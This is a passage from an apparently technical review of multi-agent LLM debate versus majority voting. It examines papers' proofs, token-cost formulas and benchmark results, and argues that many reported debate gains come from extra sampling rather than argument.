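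Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, later tested Liang and colleagues' forced-opposition protocol with Gemini 2.0 Flash on five sets of questions, most of which ask which of two responses is better. The protocol scored below a single answer on four of the five. On LLMBar, which tests whether a response follows its instructions, it reached 73.9%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer and 77.8% for a vote of seven. Hu and colleagues suggest that assigning sides gives the wrong answer an equal chance to persuade the judge.

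If wrong answers were easy to refute, an advocate assigned to one should usually lose. Hu and colleagues' result therefore counts against the simplest form of the view, although they were testing a rival to their own method on tasks the rival wasn't designed for. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared cooperative debate, opposed debate and other arrangements on a model with 7 billion parameters, and found that more elaborate structures did not consistently improve its reasoning.

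### A proof that debate beats voting

Hu and colleagues also expressed the view mathematically. They suppose that each answer depends on a latent concept θ, the agent's interpretation of the task. In the hospital example, the clinician's misreading of the tool's 90% figure was a wrong concept.

Each agent has a degree of belief in every possible concept. When it reads the responses z₁ to zₙ to a question x, it updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

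P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

Belief in a concept thus grows if the concept makes the question and the other agents' responses likely. The theorem rests on six assumptions, in which θ* is the true concept and θ′ any other:

1. **The concept determines the response.** Once an agent has settled on a concept, neither the question nor the other responses affect what it writes next: P(next z | θ, x, z₁, …, zₙ) = P(next z | θ).
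2. **The true concept gives the most accurate answers:** P(correct | θ*) > P(correct | θ′).
3. **The question fits the true concept best:** P(x | θ*) > P(x | θ′).
4. **No agent rules out any concept in advance:** P(θ) > 0.
5. **Responses are independent once the concept is fixed:** P(z₁, …, zₙ | θ) = P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ).
6. **The debate has a correct seed.** At least one of the first responses is likelier under the true concept than under any other: P(z | θ*) > P(z | θ′).

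The proof has three steps. First, Hu and colleagues compare an agent's belief in the true concept with its belief in a rival. Each response multiplies the odds of the true concept against the rival by P(z | θ*) / P(z | θ′). For the seed this ratio is above 1, so reading it raises those odds. Second, by assumption 2, an agent that believes more strongly in the true concept is more likely to answer correctly, and they conclude that the agents' average accuracy rises in every round. Third, they argue that a vote on the first answers can't be much more accurate than the average agent at the start, and that a vote on the last answers can't be much less accurate than the average agent at the end. The vote after the debate must then be more accurate than the vote before it.

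The argument has two gaps. The first is that one favourable response doesn't guarantee that the odds improve overall. Suppose an agent considers the true concept and a rival equally likely. It reads one sound response, which is three times as likely under the true concept as under the rival, and two misguided ones, each twice as likely under the rival. The odds become 3 × ½ × ½ = ¾, and belief in the true concept falls from 50% to 43%. All six assumptions can hold in this case, yet the agent becomes less likely to be right. The calculation shows only that the seed helps compared with leaving it out, not that the group improves from one round to the next.

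The other gap is in the comparison with voting. If seven independent agents are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87% of the time, so raising the average agent to 75% would not be enough to beat the first vote. The majority's advantage over the average agent grows as agents are added, whereas the proof treats it as negligible for large groups. The bound does hold on questions that agents usually get wrong. If there are two options and each agent is right 30% of the time, the majority is right only 13% of the time. Debate could improve accuracy most on such questions, but they are also the ones on which a correct seed is most outnumbered.

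Real models meet some of the assumptions better than others. The fourth is harmless, and the second is reasonable when a task has one proper interpretation. The third fails for trick questions, such as those in the TruthfulQA benchmark, which invite common misconceptions. The sixth fails whenever all the agents start wrong in the same way.

The first and fifth assumptions are the most doubtful. The first rules out an agent adopting a popular answer without the interpretation behind it, but this can happen. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the fifth may fail if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Copies of one model often do share biases, and from the second round onward every agent has read the others' answers. An agent that counts three repetitions of one mistake as three separate pieces of evidence will become too confident in it. Choi and colleagues make different assumptions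 and derive no expected improvement from debate, which supports the case for voting.

The experiments by Hu and colleagues are more favourable to debate than the proof is, though the results are mixed. They compared a vote of seven agents with a debate among seven agents of up to ten rounds, for 22 combinations of model and task. Debate scored higher in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained 0.8 to 4.1 points from debate on all six tasks. The largest change was a loss by Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 81.8% with a vote to 74.0% with debate on a set of questions about sport.

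Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results to easy tasks, on which the agents already agreed and had little to gain. That could explain a gain close to zero, but not a loss of almost eight points. Debate also used several times as many generations as the vote, so even its gains don't show that it would beat a vote with the same number of generations.

### Debate and voting at comparable cost

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, provide the best-known evidence for debate on a comparable budget. They tested 34 configurations, mainly with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with up to ten options per question. The budget ran to about 20 times the cost of a single step-by-step answer. These were the best results for each method:

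| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-Agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Debate answered 13 more questions in 1,000 correctly than self-consistency, a lead of 1.3 percentage points. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. Those margins overstate the uncertainty somewhat because all the methods answered the same questions, but the lead is still small. If debate and self-consistency differed on 100 questions, for example, chance would typically produce a gap of about ten. Picking the best of several configurations also favors the method with more settings to vary, and debate has two (the numbers of agents and rounds) while self-consistency has one.

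Wunderlich and colleagues estimate running time instead of counting tokens, which also favors debate. By their formulas, the 70B model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one, and debate involves a great deal of reading. Running time is a sensible measure for someone who runs the model on their own hardware, but a customer who pays for every token may find that debate costs more than the table suggests.

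Even at face value, the results are better evidence that reading other answers helps than that arguing about them does. Mixture-of-Agents, which involves no confrontation, scored highest. Extra rounds of debate lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more than two, though accuracy should have risen if further criticism removes further errors.

*PACE* (2026), a later comparison on the same benchmark, found no such advantage. Debate reached 56.7% on MMLU-Pro using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples reached 58.1% using 13,982. The difference in accuracy is within chance, but the vote used 29% fewer tokens. Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 points below its baseline, with a margin of error that excludes zero. *PACE* counts tokens instead of running time, which may explain part of the conflict with Wunderlich and colleagues, but their ranking of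 the methods still doesn't hold generally.

Teams of different models offer somewhat better evidence. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined Grok 4.1 in non-reasoning mode, GPT-4.1 nano and Mistral Small 3.2. The study gave the voting methods extra samples to bring their cost closer to that of a three-agent, three-round debate, and adjusted for the models' different costs. It used 100 test questions each from MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics problems), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro.

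| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vote | 64.0% | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Plain debate | 65.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Debate with trained filter | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.3% |

Plain debate beat the best vote on two of the three benchmarks. Its lead of about four points in science is among the clearest results in its favour, since that vote cost nearly as much as the debate. On MMLU-Pro it scored lower than a vote that cost about a fifth less. The order of the models also affected the scores. When Mistral answered in the first round, GPT in the second and Grok, the strongest of the three on the mathematics and science questions, in the last, plain debate rose to 69.5% in mathematics and 66.0% on MMLU-Pro but slipped to 66.3% in science. Some of debate's apparent effect may therefore come from having a strong model answer last.

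The trained filter is a small model that decides which earlier answers each agent reads. In training, it is rewarded when an agent goes from wrong to right and penalized when one goes from right to wrong. Ye and colleagues write that the filter's results end the dispute over the value of debate. But the filter beats the vote on MMLU-Pro by only 0.16 points, far less than the variation between runs, and it was trained on questions with known answers, while the vote had no training. The results do suggest that filtering the messages agents read improves debate.

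### Giving more weight to reliable agents

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, start from the same equation as Hu and colleagues but emphasise the risk it implies. If several agents share a misconception, each of their responses multiplies the odds in its favour. The paper's system, R²-MAD, tries to counter this with a memory of past debates and an estimate of each agent's reliability.

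The memory comes from debates on training questions with known answers. For every round, it stores the question, the responses, the correct answer and which agents were right. In a new debate, each agent retrieves similar situations. While the agents are divided, the search favours relevant cases that ended well. Once most of them agree, it brings in more varied cases, because the agreement may come from a shared mistake.

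The program uses the same retrieved cases to calculate confidence scores. It compares a peer's current response with that peer's responses in those cases, then calculates the share that were right, weighted by similarity. Suppose the similarities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the peer was right in the first and third cases. The confidence score is then (0.9 + 0.3) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 0.6. The program labels a response as high confidence if the score is above 0.55 and as low confidence if it is below 0.45.

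In the mathematical model, a low score reduces the exponent on a response's factor in the product. In the earlier example, one sound response and two misguided ones lowered belief in the truth to 43%. If the misguided responses each had an exponent of one half, the odds would be 3 × √½ × √½ = 1.5, and belief in the truth would rise to 60%. Real models have no such exponent to adjust, so R²-MAD puts the labels in the prompt and relies on the agent to take them into account.

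Jin and colleagues compared debates of three agents over three rounds with votes among nine samples, which matches the number of main answers. The tests covered hard mathematics problems, economics and engineering questions from MMLU-Pro, and TruthfulQA. These are the average scores:

| Model | One answer | Vote of nine | Plain debate | R²-MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5% | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% |
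| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.3% | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% |

R²-MAD had the highest average with every model, but unlike the vote, it used about 2,000 to 3,000 extra tokens per question to summarise the debate and drew on hundreds of questions with known answers. To check whether the memory alone explains the gain, Jin and colleagues gave the retrieved cases to a single agent. Across two models and two subjects, that agent averaged 62.0% and R²-MAD 66.3%. However, this test compares one answer with a whole debate. The missing baseline is a vote among nine samples that each have access to the memory.

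The plain debate with Qwen3-8B is in some ways more impressive. It beat the vote by 6.5 points on average without any memory. Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose from 67.1% to 82.1%, and engineering, where it rose from 53.5% to 63.4%. In economics, the only subject for which Jin and colleagues report token use, debate was no better than the vote but used less than half as many tokens. The gain may not be due to criticism, because each reply was limited to 6,144 tokens. If some first attempts at hard problems ran out of space, a second round would have let those agents finish. Even so, this is the largest advantage for plain debate in any of these comparisons with a similar number of generations.

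Another way to protect right answers is to debate only when the first answer seems doubtful. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026), one agent, the leader, first answers alone. The program then checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its final answer. If these are high, the process stops. Otherwise a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If doubt remains, another agent offers support, and the program may finally call in an expert. Yoa and colleagues report that this method matches the accuracy of full multi-agent systems while using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single answer.

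They also prove that the method improves on the leader's accuracy by at least

P(doubt) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that a consulted agent supplies a correct seed and δ is the resulting increase in the leader's chance of being right. If the leader is in doubt on 30% of questions, with ρ = 0.6 and δ = 0.2, the gain is at least 3.6 points. But the proof assumes that a correct seed helps and that debate does no harm without one, which are the very points in dispute. The gain is also measured against one agent, not against a vote. And an agent that is confidently wrong never faces a challenge, so the method saves money on easy questions without reaching the most stubborn errors.

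All of these experiments used models well behind the leading systems of late 2026, and Wunderlich and colleagues tested only models without extended reasoning. A stronger model might make fewer mistakes for others to find, but it might also be a better critic, so the results could change in either direction.

### How often criticism moves agents toward the truth

Final accuracy combines two opposite movements, since some wrong agents become right and some right agents become wrong. Suppose a share p of the agents is right before a round. If a wrong agent becomes right with probability r, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability h, the new share is

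p + (1 − p)r − ph.

This is higher than p only if r/h is greater than p/(1 − p). The required ratio rises with p because a more accurate group has more right agents who could be misled and fewer wrong ones who could be corrected. When half the agents are right, a wrong agent must be more likely to become right than a right agent is to become wrong. When 70% are right, it must be more than 2.3 times as likely.

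Jin and colleagues measured both movements on questions where most agents began with a wrong answer. These are some of the rates for R²-MAD:

| Model and subject | Right agents who became wrong | Wrong agents who became right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B, economics | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, economics | 16% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-4B, engineering | 46% | 13% |

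In mathematics, Qwen3-8B corrected wrong answers far more readily than it abandoned right ones, as the view predicts for errors that an agent can check. The confidence labels weren't responsible, since the rates were almost the same without them. The weaker Qwen2.5-7B did the opposite, abandoning right answers in mathematics more readily than it corrected wrong ones. Even when an error is easy to refute in principle, the agent has to be able to follow the refutation.

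Among Qwen2.5-7B agents in engineering, confidence labels reduced the share of initially correct agents that switched to a wrong answer from 41% to 26%. Across the three models and four subjects, the labels improved each of the two rates in nine of twelve cases.

These figures cover only questions on which a vote would usually fail, so almost any recovery counts as a gain for debate. They leave out questions that most agents answered correctly at first, where debate could only preserve or damage the right answer. They also lack a control in which agents reconsider their answers without debate, so some of the agents that improved might have done so alone.

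*PACE* addresses this last problem with a placebo debate, which replaces the real exchange with mismatched content. On MMLU-Pro, the real debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%. Most of the debate's accuracy therefore didn't depend on what the agents told one another.

Supporters of the view that confrontation corrects errors need to show that r/h exceeds p/(1 − p) across all questions, including those the agents would have got right without it. They also need to show that agents improve more through confrontation than by each revising alone, and that the final answer beats a vote that uses the same budget for more samples.

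## The view that voting explains the gains

A debate collects several attempts at a question and lets the agents read one another's work. On this view, nearly all the improvement over a single answer comes from the extra attempts. A program could then take the most common of the agents' first answers and skip the discussion.

### The arithmetic of a vote

If three agents are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78.4% of the time (0.343 for all three being right, plus 0.441 for exactly two). With five such agents, it is right 83.7% of the time. These are examples of the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. On yes-or-no questions, voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If five independent agents are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 32% of the time.

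With more than two possible answers, a vote can help even agents that are usually wrong. Suppose five agents are each right 40% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over three wrong options. The most common answer, with ties broken at random, is then right about 51% of the time. If every error falls on the same wrong option, the vote is right only about 32% of the time. So the value of a vote depends on how the errors are distributed as well as how many there are.

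Choi and colleagues prove a general version. Let N be the number of agents, K the number of options, and Δ the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the likeliest wrong one. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²),

which approaches 1 as N grows. The theorem is of little use for small groups, however. In the example with evenly spread errors, Δ is 0.2 and K is 4, so it applies only to groups of more than 100 agents. For five agents the direct calculation is the better guide.

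### Five agents on seven benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the first answers of five agents. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when every agent read all the others' answers over two debate rounds:

| Benchmark | One answer | Debate | Vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% |
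| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| HH-RLHF (which reply people prefer) | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B averaged 62.0% alone, 69.3% in debate and 72.4% with a vote. Averages fell in longer debates, to 70.5% for Qwen and 67.6% for Llama after five rounds. Voting scored higher than debate with a fraction of the computation, because it needs only the first answers.

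For Qwen, voting's overall lead comes entirely from the two mathematical tasks. On the other five, debate was level or ahead, averaging 70.3% against 69.1% for voting. These differences are small, and a second table in the paper gives debate a lower score in logic, which would put voting ahead there. Even so, the Qwen results don't show that voting is better than debate in general. With Llama, voting led on five of the seven benchmarks, including medicine and both commonsense tests.

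Voting also helped far more on some tasks than on others, raising Qwen's accuracy by almost 18 points in arithmetic but by less than one point in medicine. Five independent agents, each with 78.7% accuracy, would reach about 93% by voting, so Qwen's five agents must have failed on mostly the same medical questions. Copies of one model would be expected to do this. Calculation errors can produce many different wrong numbers, which rarely win a vote, but a fact missing from one copy is usually missing from all of them. Neither voting nor debate had much effect on questions that depended on such facts.

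Debate made Qwen agents less accurate in mathematics. Their independent answers to the arithmetic questions were right 81.4% of the time, but average accuracy fell to 54.0% after the first exchange. On GSM8K it fell from 87.1% to 77.4%. Choi and colleagues don't explain these falls. One possible cause is their limit of 512 tokens per reply, since an agent that discusses four other solutions has less room to finish its own.

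The method of extracting answers from the models' responses can reverse the comparison between debate and voting. With the extraction method that Du and colleagues had used, debate scored 75.3% on GSM8K and voting scored 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues told the agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting scored 94.0%. Some of debate's early advantage may therefore have come from correct first answers that the extraction method missed.

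The two methods were closer with stronger models. On GSM8K, five copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.0% with debate and 94.3% with a vote. Three copies of GPT-4 took four of the benchmarks, and their scores after one or two debate rounds were within about one point of the vote. The exception in debate's favour was a panel with roles such as doctor, psychologist and mathematician, which scored 84.2% in medicine after debating and 82.4% with a vote, a difference of only five questions.

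Choi and colleagues also tried to improve debate by helping agents keep correct answers. In one version, the program used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 83%. But freezing would raise accuracy even without debate, because an agent could guess repeatedly and stop at the first right answer. The result is therefore little evidence of whether reading other answers helps.

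Two further versions did not use the answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it matched the previous majority, and in the other, it adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30%. Both rules made debate more like voting, and both raised the two-round average to about 76%, which is better than plain debate but slightly below the original vote.

### A proof that debate leaves beliefs unchanged on average

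Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They represent an agent's belief as one positive number for each possible answer. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and they behave like counts of evidence. An agent with belief (3, 2) has three units of evidence for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 3/5.

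In a debate round, each agent reads a set of answers and adds one to its count for an answer each time that answer appears. Suppose our agent reads the answers of five peers who share its belief. On average, three will be right and two wrong. Its belief then becomes (6, 4), and its probability of answering correctly is still 0.6.

Of course, the five peers won't always split three to two. These are all the possibilities:

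| Right answers among five | Probability | New belief | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.078 | (8, 2) | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.259 | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.346 | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.230 | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.077 | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.010 | (3, 7) | 0.3 |

Multiplying each new chance by its probability and adding the products gives exactly 0.6. A single debate can move the agent toward the truth or away from it, but the average effect is zero.

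The general argument is just as short. Let S be the agent's total count and p its chance of being right, so that its count for the right answer is pS. It reads n answers, of which c are right. Its new chance of being right is

(pS + c) / (S + n).

If an agent reads n answers that are right with average probability p, the expected number of right answers, c, is np. The agent's expected new chance of being right is therefore (pS + np) / (S + n) = p. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value.

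An agent's peers are on average as accurate as the agent itself when all the agents are identical and all read one another. This condition can fail when the agents differ or when each reads only some of the others. Choi and colleagues show that when the agents differ, the group's pooled belief can still be a martingale if they all read one another and have equal total counts.

Under the model, debate makes voting slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote among five agents before the exchange is right 68.3% of the time. Afterwards, the agents have all read the same five answers and share one new belief, which may be as high as 0.8 or as low as 0.3. Averaged over the rows of the table, a vote is then right 66.7% of the time. Each agent is as accurate as before, but the agents now tend to be right or wrong together, so voting helps less.

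### Whether agents only count

The proof assumes that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a right answer with a sound derivation counts as much as a wrong answer with an obvious mistake. The case for confrontation is that agents can tell these apart. The proof can't refute that case because it assumes the opposite.

If the example is changed so that the agent gives right answers two units because their reasoning holds up when checked, its expected chance of being right rises from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round. If it instead gives wrong answers two units because they sound more confident, the chance falls to 0.51. Whether debate helps then depends on whether right or wrong answers are more persuasive, which only experiments can show.

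Choi and colleagues tested their model by tracking the agents' average accuracy over five rounds. Qwen's accuracy barely changed in medicine, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, as their model predicts, but it fell from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. Llama's accuracy in arithmetic rose from 63.4% to 69.8% between the first and second rounds. These figures begin after the first exchange, so they omit the 27-point fall in Qwen's arithmetic accuracy.

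In a more direct test, they repeated the next debate round five times from the same starting point on the formal logic questions. For both models, average accuracy stayed within about two points of where it started. This supports the prediction, but only on one benchmark of 126 questions. It also doesn't prove that the agents were counting answers. Agents who followed arguments would produce the same average if sound and misleading arguments persuaded them equally often.

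The results of Jin and colleagues are harder to reconcile with counting. When most agents start with a wrong answer, an agent that only counts the others' answers will usually move toward a wrong one. In this situation, Qwen3-8B moved toward the correct answer on mathematics problems, although the weaker Qwen2.5-7B did not. Counting is a reasonable approximation for some models and tasks but not all.

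### What a debate costs in single samples

A vote of five is a cheap opponent for a debate among five agents. *PACE* gives a formula for the number of independent samples that would use as many tokens as the debate. Suppose a single sample consists of a prompt of c tokens and an answer of ℓ tokens. With K agents and T rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round, the debate has two costs:

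- Each agent reads the prompt and writes an answer in every round, which costs KT(c + ℓ) tokens.
- In every round after the first, each agent also reads the K − 1 other answers, which adds (T − 1)K(K − 1)ℓ tokens.

Dividing the total by c + ℓ, the cost of one sample, gives

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r = ℓ/(c + ℓ) is the answer's share of a sample. For five agents, three rounds and r = 0.5, this is 15 + 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 35. The debate costs as much as 35 single samples, so a vote of five uses one seventh of its tokens.

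The second term grows with the square of the number of agents. Ten agents debating for three rounds would cost as much as 120 samples at the same r. If agents reread the messages from every earlier round, five agents debating for three rounds would cost as much as 52.5 samples instead of 35.

The formula counts all tokens equally, although providers usually charge less for input tokens than for output tokens. Many of the extra tokens in debate are input, so the difference in price may be smaller than the difference in tokens.

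If a vote matches a debate while using fewer tokens, the comparison is enough to show that the debate wasn't worth the extra tokens, even though the budgets were unequal. But if a debate beats a vote that used fewer tokens, the extra tokens might explain the win. The Qwen and Llama averages reported by Choi and colleagues are therefore strong evidence against the debates they ran, while their few results in debate's favour are only suggestive.

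### The published comparisons, counted again

*PACE* applies this reasoning to 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. It sorts the comparisons by type of baseline, such as a single answer, several samples or a system with a matched resource, and then recalculates how far each multi-agent system is ahead or behind.

Some researchers compared their multi-agent systems with both a single answer and a set of sampled answers. In these comparisons, 123 results beat the single answer, but 53 of those did not beat the set of samples. Across all comparisons with sampled or matched baselines, the multi-agent systems were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the baseline and failed to beat it in 74% of cases.

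Across the 14 pairs of model and benchmark that *PACE* takes from Choi and colleagues, a single answer averaged 67.0%, debate 71.5% and a vote 74.7%. Taking several samples and voting on them added 7.7 points, and debate lost 3.2 of those. Comparing debate only with a single answer, which is a weak baseline, would make it appear to add 4.5 points.

Two of the nine studies are earlier criticisms of debate. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues found in *Should We Be Going MAD?* (2024) that debate did not reliably beat other ways of combining answers and was sensitive to its settings. Zhang, Cui and colleagues made a similar case in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), and objected that new debate methods were often compared only with a single model given a simple prompt. By *PACE*'s count, debate was ahead of the sampled baseline in 21% of the comparisons in the first paper and 19% in the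 second. Zhang and colleagues also recommended using different models, so their criticism applies mainly to debates among copies of the same model.

The average of −4.2 points is not an estimate for multi-agent systems in general. The audit included its first five studies without a systematic search and drew the other four from seven candidates that its author had identified. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, and Zhang and colleagues supply 180 of the 516 configurations. The study by Wunderlich and colleagues, the only one that traced accuracy across a range of costs, has an average gain of two points. The audit's statistical model also predicts that a further study could find anything from a clear loss to a modest gain.

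The lost wins are also less dramatic than they sound, because only 15 of the 53 were larger than chance would readily explain even before the baseline changed. Some of the systems are pipelines that divide a task among agents, so the total doesn't measure debate alone. The audit is most useful as a warning about baselines, since its central finding, that repeated sampling raises the score debate has to beat, held in all five studies that reported both kinds of baseline.

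### Tests with equal budgets

*PACE* tested Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. It measured how accuracy rose as a vote grew from one sample to 16, then compared each method with the best voting result available for the same number of tokens. Five agents debating over three rounds scored 1.5 points below the vote, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points below to 3.5 above. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether debate or voting is more accurate, but it makes it unlikely that debate is better by more than 3.5 points.

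Mixture-of-Agents scored 7.2 points below the vote (interval 2.8 to 11.8). A debate that weighted agents' votes by their stated confidence scored 6.5 points below the vote.

The result for plain debate changes somewhat with how tokens are counted. The 16 samples used fewer tokens than the debate, so the author later added eight more, which widened the gap to 2.6 points. When only the tokens that the models wrote were counted, debate was ahead by 0.2 points. The interval includes zero in every version. Stopping after the first round and counting the five existing answers would have saved 78% of the debate's tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, a difference well within chance.

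In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) held a different resource constant, the thinking tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning. Prompts and final answers did not count toward the limit. The questions came from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two benchmarks that require a model to connect several facts. A single agent received the whole thinking budget. In the debate, two agents shared that budget, answering separately and then criticising each other before a judge picked an answer. In another arrangement, several agents answered independently and a judge picked one answer without a debate.

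These are the average scores across four models and both benchmarks:

| Thinking budget | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers, judge picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 tokens | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 tokens | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 tokens | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 tokens | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

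A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in any arrangement. From 500 tokens up, the single agent scored highest, but its lead was less than one point at the two largest budgets. The models also didn't have to use their full budgets. With the largest budget on FRAMES, Qwen3-30B used about 1,300 thinking tokens alone and 4,100 in debate, and it was slightly more accurate alone.

This is evidence against debate but not for voting, because none of the arrangements in the experiment used voting. The nearest equivalent, independent answers with a judge, did worse than debate at every budget below 10,000 tokens. Splitting a small budget among several agents leaves each with few tokens for reasoning, whether or not they talk to each other. At small budgets, one long attempt may be better than either a debate or a set of short samples.

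Tran and Kiela support their result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Agents write their messages from information they already have, so a message can't contain more information about the right answer than its source did. An ideal reasoner with the full source would gain nothing from reading the message. Real models aren't ideal reasoners, and a worked solution to a mathematics problem can help a model that couldn't find one, even though the text of the problem already determines the answer. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether reading a peer's answer is a better use of tokens than thinking for longer.

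In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) studied the trade-off between reading other agents' messages and reasoning by giving each agent a fixed window of tokens for both. If the window is 1,200 tokens, for example, and the question and instructions take 200, an independent voter has 1,000 left to reason with. An agent that must also read four 200-token messages has only 200 left.

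They tested five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of model, task, window and group size. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate was significantly better in 0.5%, with no significant difference in the rest.

Most of the vote's advantage came from small context windows. It led by 42 points on average at 1,200 tokens, but by less than one point at 6,000 tokens and above. Current models have far larger windows, so the figure of 93% exaggerates the difference most users would see. Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem in a separate measurement by giving agents the same room to reason, with or without a peer's answer to read. They found no reliable benefit from reading the answer. Across four combinations of model and task, its effect was small, and it was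 positive in some and negative in others.

### Larger models and answers that no one can count

Supporters of debate can reply that most of these tests used small models, which may be poor at recognising a good argument. The evidence on stronger models is mixed. GPT-4 gained nothing from debate in the tests by Choi and colleagues, but it was already right on almost all the arithmetic questions, so it had little to gain there. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model in Tran and Kiela's experiment. On MuSiQue, its debates beat the standard single agent by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Prompting the single agent to analyse the question at greater length reduced the lead to between zero and three points. Some of debate's benefit here may therefore have come from prompting the model to think more.

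Better designs might also help debate. *PACE* cites *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), in which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues chose more varied starting answers and weighted the agents by confidence. Their debates beat plain debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. Confidence weighting lowered accuracy in *PACE*'s own experiment, so the gain may depend on the variety of the starting answers or on how well a model can judge its own reliability.

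The other reply is that nearly all these benchmarks have short answers, which are easy to count. A vote can't merge three free-form reports. Choi and colleagues suggest grouping texts by similarity of meaning, but two reports can be very similar and still differ on the one point that matters. They did test debate on summaries of 30 news articles, scoring them by word overlap with a reference summary. The best agent scored 27.6 before the debate and 28.3 after three rounds. They didn't compare this with a vote, and the test was too small to show much about whether the summaries became more accurate.

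This reply limits the use of voting, but it doesn't show that agents need to argue. An aggregator can read independent answers and merge them without debate. *PACE* therefore proposes comparing debates over free-form text with an aggregator that reads independent answers once, using the same number of tokens.

The hospital case shows what such a comparison would have to measure. Just by reading the three initial answers, an aggregator could keep the lawyer's warning about liability, which a vote would lose. Debate would be worth the extra computation if it also exposed the clinician's mistake about how many flagged patients are critically ill, and an aggregator using the same amount of computation would have missed it.

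## The view that confrontation produces agreement rather than truth

On the voting view, discussion mostly wastes tokens. A harsher view is that discussion does damage, because agents that read one another's answers tend to give up their own, and the group ends up agreeing without becoming more accurate.

Take three agents that are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Suppose that after reading one another's answers, every agent simply adopts the majority's:

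| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote is right | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Average agent is right | 60.0% | 64.8% |
| All three agree | 28.0% | 100% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 6.4% | 35.2% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 77.1% | 64.8% |

Debate can do harm even when it leaves accuracy unchanged, as it does here, because agreement can lose its value as evidence. Before the exchange, the majority was right 77% of the time when all three agents agreed and 60% of the time when they split, so a user had reason to check the split answers first. Afterwards the agents agree on every answer, so the user can no longer use disagreement to decide which ones to check.

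### Debate compared with revising alone

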